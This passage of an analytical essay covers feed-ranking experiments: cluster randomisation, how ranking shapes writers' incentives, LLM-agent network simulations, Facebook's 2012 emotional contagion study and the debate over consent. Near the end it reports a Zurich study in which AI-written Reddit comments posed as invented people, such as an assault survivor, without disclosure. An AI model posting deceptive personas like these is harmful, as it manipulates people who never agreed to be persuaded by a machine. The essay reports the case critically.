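Treating whole areas is one form of cluster randomisation. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, proposed a version for social networks. Researchers map who interacts with whom, and a program then divides the people into clusters with as few ties as possible between them. The researchers randomly assign each cluster a feed, which everyone in it gets.

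People in a treated cluster then have more treated contacts than people in an untreated one, and the spillover no longer cancels. In the worked example:

**effect measured = 1 + 0.5 × share of contacts inside the cluster**

If all of a person's contacts were in the same cluster as them, the trial would measure the full 1.5. In real networks, some contacts are in other clusters. In one Facebook test that Karrer and colleagues describe, about 40% of interactions stayed within clusters, and at that rate the trial would measure 1.2.

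That test concerned Stories, posts that disappear after a day. Facebook replaced a row of emojis with a single button that opened them, and ran individual and cluster trials side by side for two weeks. In both, viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. The individual trial found no detectable change in the emoji replies that people received on their stories (+0.7%, give or take 2.4), because treated and untreated posters had the same mix of viewers. The cluster trial found a fall of 6.4%, give or take 0.9. Every reply sent is also a reply received, so a launch to everybody should have cut the replies posters received by about 24%, but even the cluster trial measured little more than a quarter of that fall.

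Randomising clusters rather than individuals makes estimates less precise. People who are connected tend to resemble each other, so a second person from the same cluster adds less information than a stranger would. If each cluster has 100 people and 5% of the variation in attitudes lies between clusters, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six, times what it would be with individuals. A trial that needed 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD would then need about 9,300. In the jobs test, the margin of error was 5 percentage points with individuals and 18 with local areas.

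Bigger clusters keep more of the spillover inside each cluster but leave fewer clusters to compare. In simulations from *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025), an intermediate cluster size gave the smallest overall error. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) found that clustering helps most when people influence each other strongly and the network has many tight local groups. Clustering may therefore work better for Facebook friendships than for X, where people argue with strangers.

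Karrer and colleagues chose their two cases as illustrations, and expect that many changes to Facebook don't need a cluster trial. Nobody has published a cluster trial that measures polarisation. Academics who recruit scattered volunteers can't run one, because they don't control the feeds of the volunteers' contacts. So the size and direction of the spillover on political hostility are unknown.

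### What writers learn from ranking

Politicians, news outlets and commentators write for thousands of people, and many employ staff to track which posts do well. A trial that changes the feed for a small share of users gives them little reason to post differently. If a trial covered one user in 10,000, a party with 600,000 followers would have about 60 of them in it. The party would keep writing for the rest, so treated and untreated users would see posts drawn from the same supply.

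In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking for all users to favour comments and reshares. A Facebook team wrote a report in April 2019 about a research trip to the European Union, and a Washington Post article reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021) describes the leaked report. Politicians told the team that the change had altered politics "for the worse", and mainstream parties in several countries complained of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics". The Polish party's shift to 80% negative posts comes from the same report.

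Some political parties said they had changed their policies as well as their tone, shifting to positions that "resonated more on the platform", according to a Wall Street Journal article in the records of the US Congress (2021). Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in India and Taiwan also said the change to Facebook's news feed had forced them to be more negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, said that staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

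The people making these complaints have a motive to blame the algorithm rather than their own party for its attack posts. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, checked the complaints against public posts. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts by the main Polish parties had done well, but after that their negative posts became more likely to get many shares. The content of the parties' posts fits the complaints less well. The opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before Facebook's change, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018.

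Batorski looked only at official pages, and parties often leave attacks to others. For example, Law and Justice's campaign rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its main account. Still, his figures are better evidence that Facebook users began to reward negative posts than that parties responded by writing more of them.

American data have a similar gap. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports on a study of local party pages that found a shift in late 2018. The researchers said they could not tell what had caused it without access to the algorithm. Everyone got the new ranking, so there was no control group.

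Attacks on the other side may draw engagement under any ranking, because people choose to share them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts and found that posts about the opposing side were consistently shared more than posts about the author's own side. The effect was much stronger for politicians than for news outlets.

Experiments suggest that likes and shares teach people to express outrage. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), trained a program to recognise outrage in tweets and followed 7,331 Twitter users over time. People whose outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage afterwards. The researchers found the same effect in two experiments, with 240 participants in all, where they controlled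 the feedback. People also copied the tone of those around them, and likes and shares made less difference in networks where outrage was already common.

These experiments show that people learn from rewards, but a chronological feed has likes too, so they don't show that ranking makes the rewards favour outrage. Users' posting hardly changed in the eight-week Bluesky experiment, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers changed what participants saw and not who saw their posts. Someone with a calmer feed still got as many likes for an angry post as before.

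Ranking can also encourage people to write better posts. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which the platform rewards writers with viewers' attention. In this model, it can be worthwhile to show some viewers posts they don't much value, because the extra audience encourages the writer to produce something better for everyone else. For example, a feed might give local reporters more readers than they would otherwise get. If a trial removed their less popular articles from a few users' feeds, those users might be happier. But if the platform removed those articles for everyone, the reporters might stop writing, and users would lose the good articles too.

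Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. Writers learn from it what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to read. On this view, engagement ranking could do serious damage even if experiments on persuasion find weak or mixed effects. In a recent trial on Facebook and Instagram, researchers removed sources that repeatedly post falsehoods from users' feeds and found no measurable change in those users' beliefs, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. But those sources kept the rest of their audience, so the trial could not show what they would have published without that audience.

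Clementson is right that the two findings can both be true. But null results from viewer experiments can't refute this argument, so it needs separate evidence. For political posts, that evidence is mostly the parties' testimony and Batorski's mixed figures. Directly measuring what people write under different rankings would provide much better evidence.

### Division without engagement ranking

Changing the ranking for everyone might also achieve little. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small social network with 500 users, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each had a profile drawn from a survey of American voters, including age, religion, interests and party. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user, who could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. A user's feed had ten posts, five from accounts they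 followed and five popular ones from strangers.

The users soon divided along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index:

**E–I index = (ties across groups − ties within groups) ÷ all ties**

It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of ties were within a group. Users who were more partisan also had slightly more followers, but that correlation was weak (0.11) and almost absent in one run.

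Half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for how often they had been reposted, so the paper is not quite accurate in describing this as happening without recommendation algorithms. A better test is the version in which strangers' posts appeared newest first. The most-followed account then had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but users were no less inclined to follow their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Showing users more posts from the other party did little. The largest improvement came from promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, but about 87% of ties were still within a group.

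Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is that reposts introduce people to new accounts. If users repost what stirs their partisan feelings, they and their followers will come across more partisan accounts and follow them, whether or not an algorithm ranks the feed. This is a strong reason to doubt that new algorithms would help much. The simulation changed the feed for everybody, so its results include the effects users have on one another, which a trial on individuals would miss.

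A simulation of this kind can show that a set of rules is enough to produce a pattern, but not that people follow those rules. The agents' choices come from a language model trained on human writing, including what people wrote on platforms that had ranked posts by engagement for years. If ranking got people into the habit of reposting in a partisan way, the agents may have the same habit, and taking the ranking out of the simulation wouldn't remove it. The researchers got the same broad patterns from two other language models, but those were trained on similar text. The agents don't run for office or sell newspapers, so the simulation is a poor test of Clementson's argument. It also measures who follows whom, not how much anyone dislikes the other side.

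Larooij and Törnberg call their results a starting point, and warn that agents can be biased and are hard to check against real behaviour. Researchers have begun to do some of that checking. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), from researchers at the University of Warsaw and Meta, gave real X posts to 13,835 agents and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news higher in the feed worked best. A comparable study of people was available for one of the three, adding news posts, and the agents responded in the same direction and by a similar amount for each dose. This is a good reason to use agents to choose which designs to try on people. It is much weaker support for simulations of how a whole network develops, because nobody has been able to compare those with a real network that grew without ranking.

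### Tests on whole regions and countries

A platform could settle much of this by extending the design that Facebook used for Stories. It would randomly assign each region of a country to one of three conditions: everyone gets a feed that gives posts no credit for replies, a few scattered individuals get it, or nobody does. If treated people's attitudes changed by the same amount in the first two conditions, spillovers would be small, and the existing trials would be a fair guide to full adoption. If they changed more where everyone had the new feed, those trials would have understated the effect, and if they changed less, the trials would have overstated it.

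The test would need to run for a year or more, to give writers time to notice. Researchers would also have to record what local politicians and newspapers posted. If Clementson is right, their posts should become less hostile in the fully treated regions. If Larooij and Törnberg are right, people who open new accounts there should still follow mostly their own side. (Long-standing users are less informative, since the old ranking helped choose the accounts they follow.)

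National politicians would still write for the whole country. To find out whether they respond to the new ranking, the platform could randomise politicians instead of readers. For all readers, it would stop counting replies when ranking posts by a random half of a country's legislators. But rivals answer each other's attacks, so this might also miss part of the effect. The cleanest test would be to introduce the new feed in about two dozen countries in random order, though with so few countries it could detect only a large change.

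Australia may provide a rougher test. On 25 November 2026 its Parliament passed a law that includes a plan called My Feed, My Way. Platforms will have to notify all users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition, with the detailed rules still to come. It also notes that a feed of followed accounts need not be chronological, so a platform could still rank those posts by engagement.

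Australians will choose whether to turn recommendations off, and those who do will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little. Comparing Australian politicians' posts with those of New Zealand politicians, before and after the change, would be more useful, although an election in either country could obscure the difference. If the rules required platforms to notify regions in random order, some several months before others, researchers could compare whole regions during the gap. That would understate the effect of a compulsory change if few people turned recommendations off, but it could reach millions of users who would never have volunteered for a study.

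## Experiments on users' emotions and the question of consent

A test on whole regions would change the feeds of millions of people who had not agreed to take part. In 2014 Facebook provoked a public outcry by publishing a smaller experiment of this kind, which altered people's feeds to find out whether emotions spread through them.

### One week in January 2012

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Kramer worked for Facebook, while Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. Facebook did not ask the participants beforehand or tell them afterwards.

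Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group's News Feed and some negative posts from another's. Each time a person in either group loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user number. The post could still appear the next time the feed loaded, and it remained visible on the page of the friend who had posted it.

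Each experimental group had its own control group, which lost the same proportion of posts, chosen at random. A single control group would not have been a fair comparison for both, because a 10% chance of omission removes 4.68% of the feed if it applies to positive posts but only 2.24% if it applies to negative ones. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted a status update that week, and the researchers counted the emotional words in those updates.

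| Posts withheld | Positive words, as a share of all words written | Negative words, as a share of all words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

All four changes are in the direction that emotional contagion would predict, but they are tiny. The two largest are 0.02 standard deviations, which the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook* (2014), compares to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. Participants wrote 122 million words, or roughly 200 each, so withholding positive posts led to about one fewer positive word for every five people over the week. It had a bigger effect on how much people wrote, which fell by 3.3% relative to their control group, or six or seven words each.

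Kramer and his co-authors argue that small effects add up on a site as large as Facebook. They illustrate this with their smallest result, the rise in negative words, which they put at 0.001 SD and equate with hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The 0.001 looks like a misprint. For two groups of equal size:

**effect in SDs ≈ 2 × t ÷ √(number of people)**

Here t is the effect divided by its standard error. The paper reports a t of 2.71 for about 310,000 people, which works out to an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. The same calculation reproduces the other three published effects.

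### Counting words and measuring feelings

*Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (Meyer, 2014) reports a criticism of the software by John Grohol, the founder of the website Psych Central. Grohol used the sentence "I am not happy" as an example of text the software misreads, because it contains a positive word. He argued that the software suits novels and essays, where a few misread words hardly matter, better than updates of a dozen words. Facebook used the same word lists to choose which posts to withhold, so people who were meant to see fewer cheerful posts also missed some complaints.

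Random errors of this sort usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they don't show that the contagion was imaginary. A more serious problem is that people don't write down everything they feel. Yarkoni imagines someone who opens Facebook to post about a great day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has just died, and decides to keep quiet. That person posts fewer positive words out of tact, and their mood may not have changed.

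Kramer and his co-authors reply that people were not simply copying what they read, since withholding negative posts also made them write more positive words. But tact would have the same result, because people may feel freer to celebrate when nobody in their feed is grieving, and freer to complain when nobody is celebrating. The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Piccardi and colleagues provided better evidence that feeds can change moods in a 2024 experiment by asking people about their anger while they were scrolling, though the experiment concerned political hostility rather than friends' good and bad news.

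Facebook could also study emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain, which changed the emotional content of people's status updates and of their friends' updates in cities where it wasn't raining. Rain in one city can't directly affect moods in another, so the friends' updates must have changed through some kind of contact, though this might have happened outside Facebook, such as by phone. Kramer co-wrote the paper, which came out three months before the News Feed experiment was published.

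Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, likewise avoided altering feeds and gave ethical concerns as a reason. They compared what Twitter users saw in one week of September 2014 with what those users then wrote. This comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because friends often share a mood for other reasons, such as a football result, and the researchers had to estimate how much of the similarity to discount.

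### Who reviewed the experiment

According to the paper, the experiment complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Robinson Meyer reports that the policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added that May.

In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule define informed consent for most academic research. Researchers must explain a study's purpose, duration and risks, and tell people that they may refuse. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve the plan first. An article from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, *Informed consent in social media research* (2014), concludes that clicking "Agree" on blanket terms of use does not meet these requirements.

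But the Common Rule applies only to federally funded research and to institutions that have promised to follow it. Cornell had made that promise, but Facebook hadn't. Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review, because Hancock had worked only with results that Facebook had already collected and so was not "directly engaged in human research". This is hard to reconcile with the published paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", meaning that a regulated institution gives enough of the work to an unregulated one that nobody has to obtain consent.

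The board could have reviewed the experiment and still excused the researchers from asking for consent. The Common Rule allows this if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. Yarkoni thinks the experiment would have qualified. A board might well have agreed that the risk was minimal, since "minimal" means no riskier than daily life, and a Facebook user may read about a death or a cancer diagnosis on any ordinary day. Whether asking for consent was impracticable is less clear, since Meta later recruited tens of thousands of volunteers for its 2020 election experiments. Nobody informed the participants in the original experiment afterwards.

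Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, told The Atlantic that she had been concerned until the authors said a local board had approved the study. She later explained that their letter described approval to use a "pre-existing dataset". In July 2014 the journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*, in which its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. But the journal's own policy is to follow the rule, and Verma was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

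Grimmelmann and a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, went further and told Maryland's attorney general that Facebook had broken federal and state law on human research. They made the same allegation against the dating site OkCupid, which had deliberately given some users bad matches. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* objects that, on this reading, companies in many industries could break the law by testing a basic product change. This is a good reason not to require a review board for every minor product change, but a weaker objection to requiring one for experiments that set out to change people's emotions.

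### The objection to changing moods unasked

Some of the critics' complaints concern procedures that Facebook could have corrected while running much the same experiment. According to AcaWiki's summary of Grimmelmann's article, users could not opt out and never found out whether they had taken part, and Facebook included minors without telling their parents.

The more basic complaint is about interference. In *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research* (2015), Grimmelmann observes that many people objected less to any added risk than to the manipulation itself, which they saw as an affront to their dignity and autonomy. People have some control over their own moods and can, for example, put off a sad film or avoid a gloomy friend. Facebook set out to shift those moods in a way users couldn't detect, for a purpose that wasn't theirs, and the paper reporting the experiment presents the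 fact that contagion happens "without their awareness" as a finding. On this view, the manipulation was wrong however small its effect, just as reading someone's diary is wrong even if it contains nothing interesting.

Yarkoni answers that Facebook's feed has always been contrived, because the company chooses what people see every time they log in, usually to keep them on the site. He considers scientific research a better reason than those behind most of what the company does. In the experiment, Facebook also only removed posts, and did not write or add anything designed to upset people.

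Grimmelmann accepts that an experimental feed does not differ in kind from an ordinary one, but he distinguishes changes to a feed by their purpose. Demoting spam serves the user directly. Testing a new spam filter serves users in general but may leave the people in the test worse off, and medical researchers ask for consent in the same situation. Christian Rudder of OkCupid defended the bad matches as this kind of test, since they helped check that the matching algorithm worked. Facebook couldn't easily make even that argument, because the paper describes basic research with no obvious use to the people in it. Grimmelmann adds that ordinary feeds also affect emotions, but that altering a feed *in order to* affect them is more troubling.

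Public reactions suggest that many people judge experiments by their purpose. An earlier Facebook experiment on 61 million users had encouraged some of them to vote, also without specific consent. Yarkoni cites an estimate that its message may have raised turnout by as much as 0.6%, which matters far more than a fifth of a word. Yet Grimmelmann recalls a much more muted response than in 2014, perhaps because people approved of the civic aim. The 2014 outcry is therefore poor evidence that people care about consent as such.

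The distinction between aims and side effects is also a weaker defence of ordinary ranking than it seems. A company that rewards replies, and knows that people reply to posts that anger them, can expect to cause anger even if it doesn't want to. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether causing harm knowingly is as bad as causing it on purpose. Anyone who thinks the two are nearly equally bad should object more strongly to the ranking than to the experiment, because the ranking affects all users and runs continuously.

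A tiny average effect is also compatible with a large effect on a few people. A drop of 0.02 SD in a group of 155,000 could come entirely from 3,100 people who each changed by a whole standard deviation. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published averages can't rule it out. In the comments below Yarkoni's essay, one reader asked about people already contemplating suicide. Yarkoni replied that one can imagine such a case for any study, however boring, and that what matters is how likely it is compared with everyday life. Review boards are supposed to judge risk this way. But this doesn't address the complaint about interference, and Facebook could easily have reduced the risk by leaving out minors and letting people decline.

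### Accepting either policy but not the comparison

Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they give some users version A of a product and others version B, then compare the results. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer describes an "A/B illusion", in which critics mistakenly find it more suspicious to assign people to A or B at random than to give everyone A without testing it. She and the psychologist Christopher Chabris made the argument again in a newspaper article quoted in *Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015). They wrote that when Facebook started, it changed how people share emotional news, with unknown effects on their moods, and nobody thought it needed users' consent.

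The difference in scale supports Meyer's argument. If seeing fewer positive posts does make people unhappy, the experiment exposed about 172,000 people to that harm for one week. Had Facebook introduced the same change as an untested improvement for 500 million users and kept it for a year, the total exposure would have been about 150,000 times as great, and probably nobody would have known.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that the director has it printed on doctors' badges, others that the director puts it on posters, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other to find out which works better. On a scale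 of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

People might have objected because they thought one option was obviously better and the experiment denied it to half the patients. The researchers therefore wrote another version about two approved blood-pressure drugs, called only A and B. People still rated the experiment 0.96 SD lower than prescribing one of the drugs to everyone. In a further version, patients saw whichever doctor was free and each doctor prescribed one of the drugs to all their patients, so chance decided the treatment even without an experiment. The gap shrank to 0.64 SD. In the four studies where the researchers analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although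 nobody had asked those patients either.

The effect did not appear when the policies were forms of basic income. When the researchers repeated the last drug study with another survey company, the gap was only 0.15 SD and not quite significant. In 2023 Nina Mazar and two colleagues reproduced the original finding but mostly failed to find it in six modified versions, and concluded that it doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed many things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. It seems safe to say that many people have this reaction, and that its strength depends on how the question is asked.

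Meyer and colleagues list the Facebook experiment among their real-world examples, but it doesn't fit their argument well. The argument applies when people would accept either option on its own, and users would hardly have accepted an announcement that Facebook would start hiding up to nine-tenths of their friends' happy posts. Microsoft researchers surveyed people in July 2014, and 57% of those who had heard of the experiment said they would not want someone they cared about to be in it. A comparison of ranked and chronological feeds fits the argument much better, since platforms have offered both to everyone.

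A test spares future users a bad feed only if the company uses the result to choose what is good for them. Facebook learned that people write less when it hides positive posts, which gives it a commercial reason to show more of them. If a test showed that angry posts keep people writing, the company would have the same reason to show more of those. This weakens the argument from scale, because a firm that tests everything may just become better at choosing feeds that serve the firm.

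Publishing the results helps because outsiders can use them to press for improvements. Yarkoni predicted that, because of the backlash, companies would keep experimenting but stop publishing. He was at least partly wrong, since Meta later allowed academics to publish much more intrusive feed experiments, conducted with volunteers in 2020.

Someone drawn to Meyer's argument can also resolve the inconsistency by requiring consent for the untested rollout too. Meyer and colleagues concede that this is often reasonable. For a feed, though, it would mean asking every user about every change to the weights, and X changed several weights between August and December 2026 alone.

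### Debriefing and consent to a class of studies

Full disclosure in advance could ruin an experiment on emotions, because people who know that their feed contains fewer happy posts may start watching their own mood. Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways.

One option is to tell people afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data. Facebook knew whose feeds it had altered and could have sent them all a message. This would have dealt with the secrecy, and having to write the message might have made the researchers think harder about the design. But it would not have met the objection to interference, because withdrawing the data would not undo the week participants spent with an altered feed.

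The other is to ask people in advance for consent to a class of studies. A platform could ask its users whether it may include them in experiments that change the emotional tone of their feed for up to a few weeks, and tell them the details later. Only an explicit yes would count, and anyone could refuse or withdraw without losing their account. In the discussion below Yarkoni's essay, one critic suggested something similar, a notice telling participants that their exposure to positive and negative information might change.

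Although that sounds like the blanket permission that Grimmelmann rejects, a user can refuse it and stay on Facebook, which the terms of service don't allow. It is also one sentence long, whereas Facebook's 2014 policy ran to more than 9,000 words. Together with a debriefing, it would answer most of the critics' case, including most of the complaint about interference, because people who agree to have their moods nudged have made that choice themselves. But someone who ticks a box about emotional tone has not agreed to a study that tries to make them as miserable as possible, which would need its own request and an independent review.

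If large companies asked for consent to each of the thousands of tests they run, people would stop reading the notices, as another of Yarkoni's readers pointed out. Grimmelmann doesn't want to stop companies from experimenting. "We're just saying that when companies do experiments, they must do them ethically", he wrote in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014). It makes sense to ask for consent when a test deliberately targets feelings, political views or vulnerable people, but a test of two shades of blue can go ahead without it.

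### From internal review to undisclosed bots

Facebook made a similar distinction in October 2014, but used it to decide which projects needed more review. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, admitted that the company should have considered "other non-experimental ways to do this research". Under the new rules, studies of "deeply personal" matters such as emotions, or of particular groups of people, would get an enhanced review, according to Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014). Facebook (2014) also required further review for work with academics. It set up a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and added research practices to the six-week training course for new engineers.

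A commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center (2014) asked whether the lawyers and privacy staff on Facebook's review panel had any training in research ethics, and whether a data scientist could appeal if the panel rejected a good study without reason. It warned that university boards wrongly approve some studies and wrongly reject others, so Facebook might be copying a system that already worked badly. A panel of employees also has a conflict of interest. A good panel may prevent dangerous experiments, but it can't give consent for users, even when an experiment is harmless.

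University boards still sometimes reason as Cornell's did. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries* used Meta's A/B testing tool to show people in six countries different advertisements for vaccination. The researchers did not seek consent, and the University of Texas at Austin's board exempted the study because Meta handled everything and gave them only totals. That reasoning concerns the protection of people's data, not whether anyone may try to influence them, though people expect advertisements to be persuasive. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, writing about experiments on LinkedIn in *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, concludes that companies have chosen not to follow research ethics and that only regulation, or users leaving, will change this.

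Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Neither the forum's users nor its moderators knew about the experiment. The bots wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the bots claimed to be, among others, a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A team member checked every comment for harmful content before it went up.

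This time an ethics committee had reviewed the project, which included three other studies, beforehand, a university spokeswoman told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its opinions are not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning, while the university stood by its approval of the study. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

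The researchers had argued, correctly, that society needs to know how persuasive such bots can be in order to defend itself. The moderators feared that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's advisory commission on biomedical ethics, takes the strict view that researchers have to inform participants of even low risks.

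The defences of Facebook's experiment don't justify this one, because Facebook withheld real posts, whereas the Zurich team added false ones. Meyer's argument doesn't apply either, because Reddit's users would not have accepted covert bots with invented life stories as a policy on its own, and the platform's rules prohibited them. By inviting people to change their minds, the forum's members had agreed to persuasion, but not from a machine posing as a rape survivor. The researchers could have recruited members who knew that some replies might come from AI, and told them at the end which ones did. Suspicious volunteers might have been harder to persuade, so the results would have been less realistic, but they would probably have been published.

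### What asking people costs

Recent feed experiments have mostly followed that model. Piccardi and colleagues and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge altered feeds only for people who had installed their software. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reproduces the instructions for the Bluesky experiment in its supplement. The researchers said they were interested in how different feeds affect people's experience, and that volunteers' feeds might or might not seem different. They promised full details after eight weeks, along with the option of keeping the new feed. Volunteers therefore knew that their feed might change and for how long, but not what the researchers expected to find.

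The main cost is that volunteers are unusual. Random assignment gives a fair estimate for the people who take part, but:

**average effect on all users = share who would volunteer × effect on them + share who wouldn't × effect on the rest**

If 1% of users would volunteer for an experiment and a new feed makes those volunteers 0.03 standard deviations (SD) happier, the average effect on all users could be almost zero or 0.06 SD, depending on how the feed affects the other 99%. Reweighting the sample can't correct for differences that researchers haven't measured. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who dislike experiments rarely volunteer for them, a difference that is hard to measure.

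A study's entry requirements narrow the sample further. The Bluesky team accepted only accounts with some activity, a profile picture or biography, and posts entirely in English, mainly to keep out people who were signing up several times for the money. Somebody who reads a lot and never posts might not have qualified. Facebook's 2012 experiment did not rely on volunteers, but its sample was not perfectly representative either, because it could measure only people who posted that week.

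Small effects are also expensive to detect. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD, like the one Facebook found, takes about 39,000 people in each group. At the $20 per person that Piccardi and colleagues paid, two groups that size would cost nearly $1.6 million. But researchers who have consent can do things that would be indefensible without it. They can make a larger change to the feed, and they can ask people how they feel instead of counting emotional words in their posts. Piccardi and colleagues detected changes in anger and sadness with 1,256 people. For questions about emotion, researchers may well learn more from a few thousand people who agreed to take part than from 689,003 who didn't know they were being studied.

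### People whose posts move down

Volunteers can consent to changes in what they read, but not on behalf of the people who wrote it, and every reranking experiment leaves some of those writers with fewer readers.

Most writers lost a negligible part of their audience. In 2012 about 172,000 of Facebook's more than half a billion users were in the group that saw fewer negative posts. A writer with 200 friends would have had 0.07 of a friend in that group on average, or about a third of a friend if only one user in five read Facebook in English. A few cases would still have been painful. If a woman had posted that her father had died, her closest friend might have had a 90% chance of missing the post each time they opened the feed. Neither of them had agreed to that, and the friend's silence could have hurt her.

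Readers in the recent experiments had agreed to take part, which makes a moral difference as well as a legal one. Nobody is entitled to a place in somebody else's feed. Readers may mute a writer or delete the app without asking permission, so they may also let a researcher's program sort their feeds for ten days. Requiring consent from writers as well would make feed research impossible, because a single feed contains posts by hundreds of people. Requiring it from the volunteers' friends, who may see slightly different posts because of spillover, would also make the research impossible.

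The answer changes when an experiment targets the people who write posts. If a platform stopped counting replies when ranking posts by a random half of a country's legislators, some of them could lose a large part of their audience, perhaps shortly before an election. Those legislators would be subjects of the experiment, regardless of what readers had agreed to. Asking each of them for consent would not work well, because those who gain most from angry replies would refuse and bias the comparison. They also hold public office and have no more right to a favourable ranking formula than anyone else. The platform would owe them public notice before the test, a random draw that outsiders can check, and approval from a body that neither the platform nor any political party controls.

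## What it means for a feed to harm someone

A review board needs some idea of what counts as harm to judge whether an experiment's risks are minimal. Critics and defenders of ordinary feeds need one too, but they often fail to address each other's arguments because they mean different things by harm. A feed might harm people by leaving them worse off than an alternative would, by giving them what they would reject on reflection, by setting back their interests or reshaping their preferences, or by damaging public life, even if no individual user feels the effect.

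### Worse off than under an alternative

On the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a platform takes an action a, such as showing a ranked feed, in circumstances x, and the outcome for the user is y. To find the harm h, compare this with a default action ā, such as showing a chronological feed:

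**h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))**

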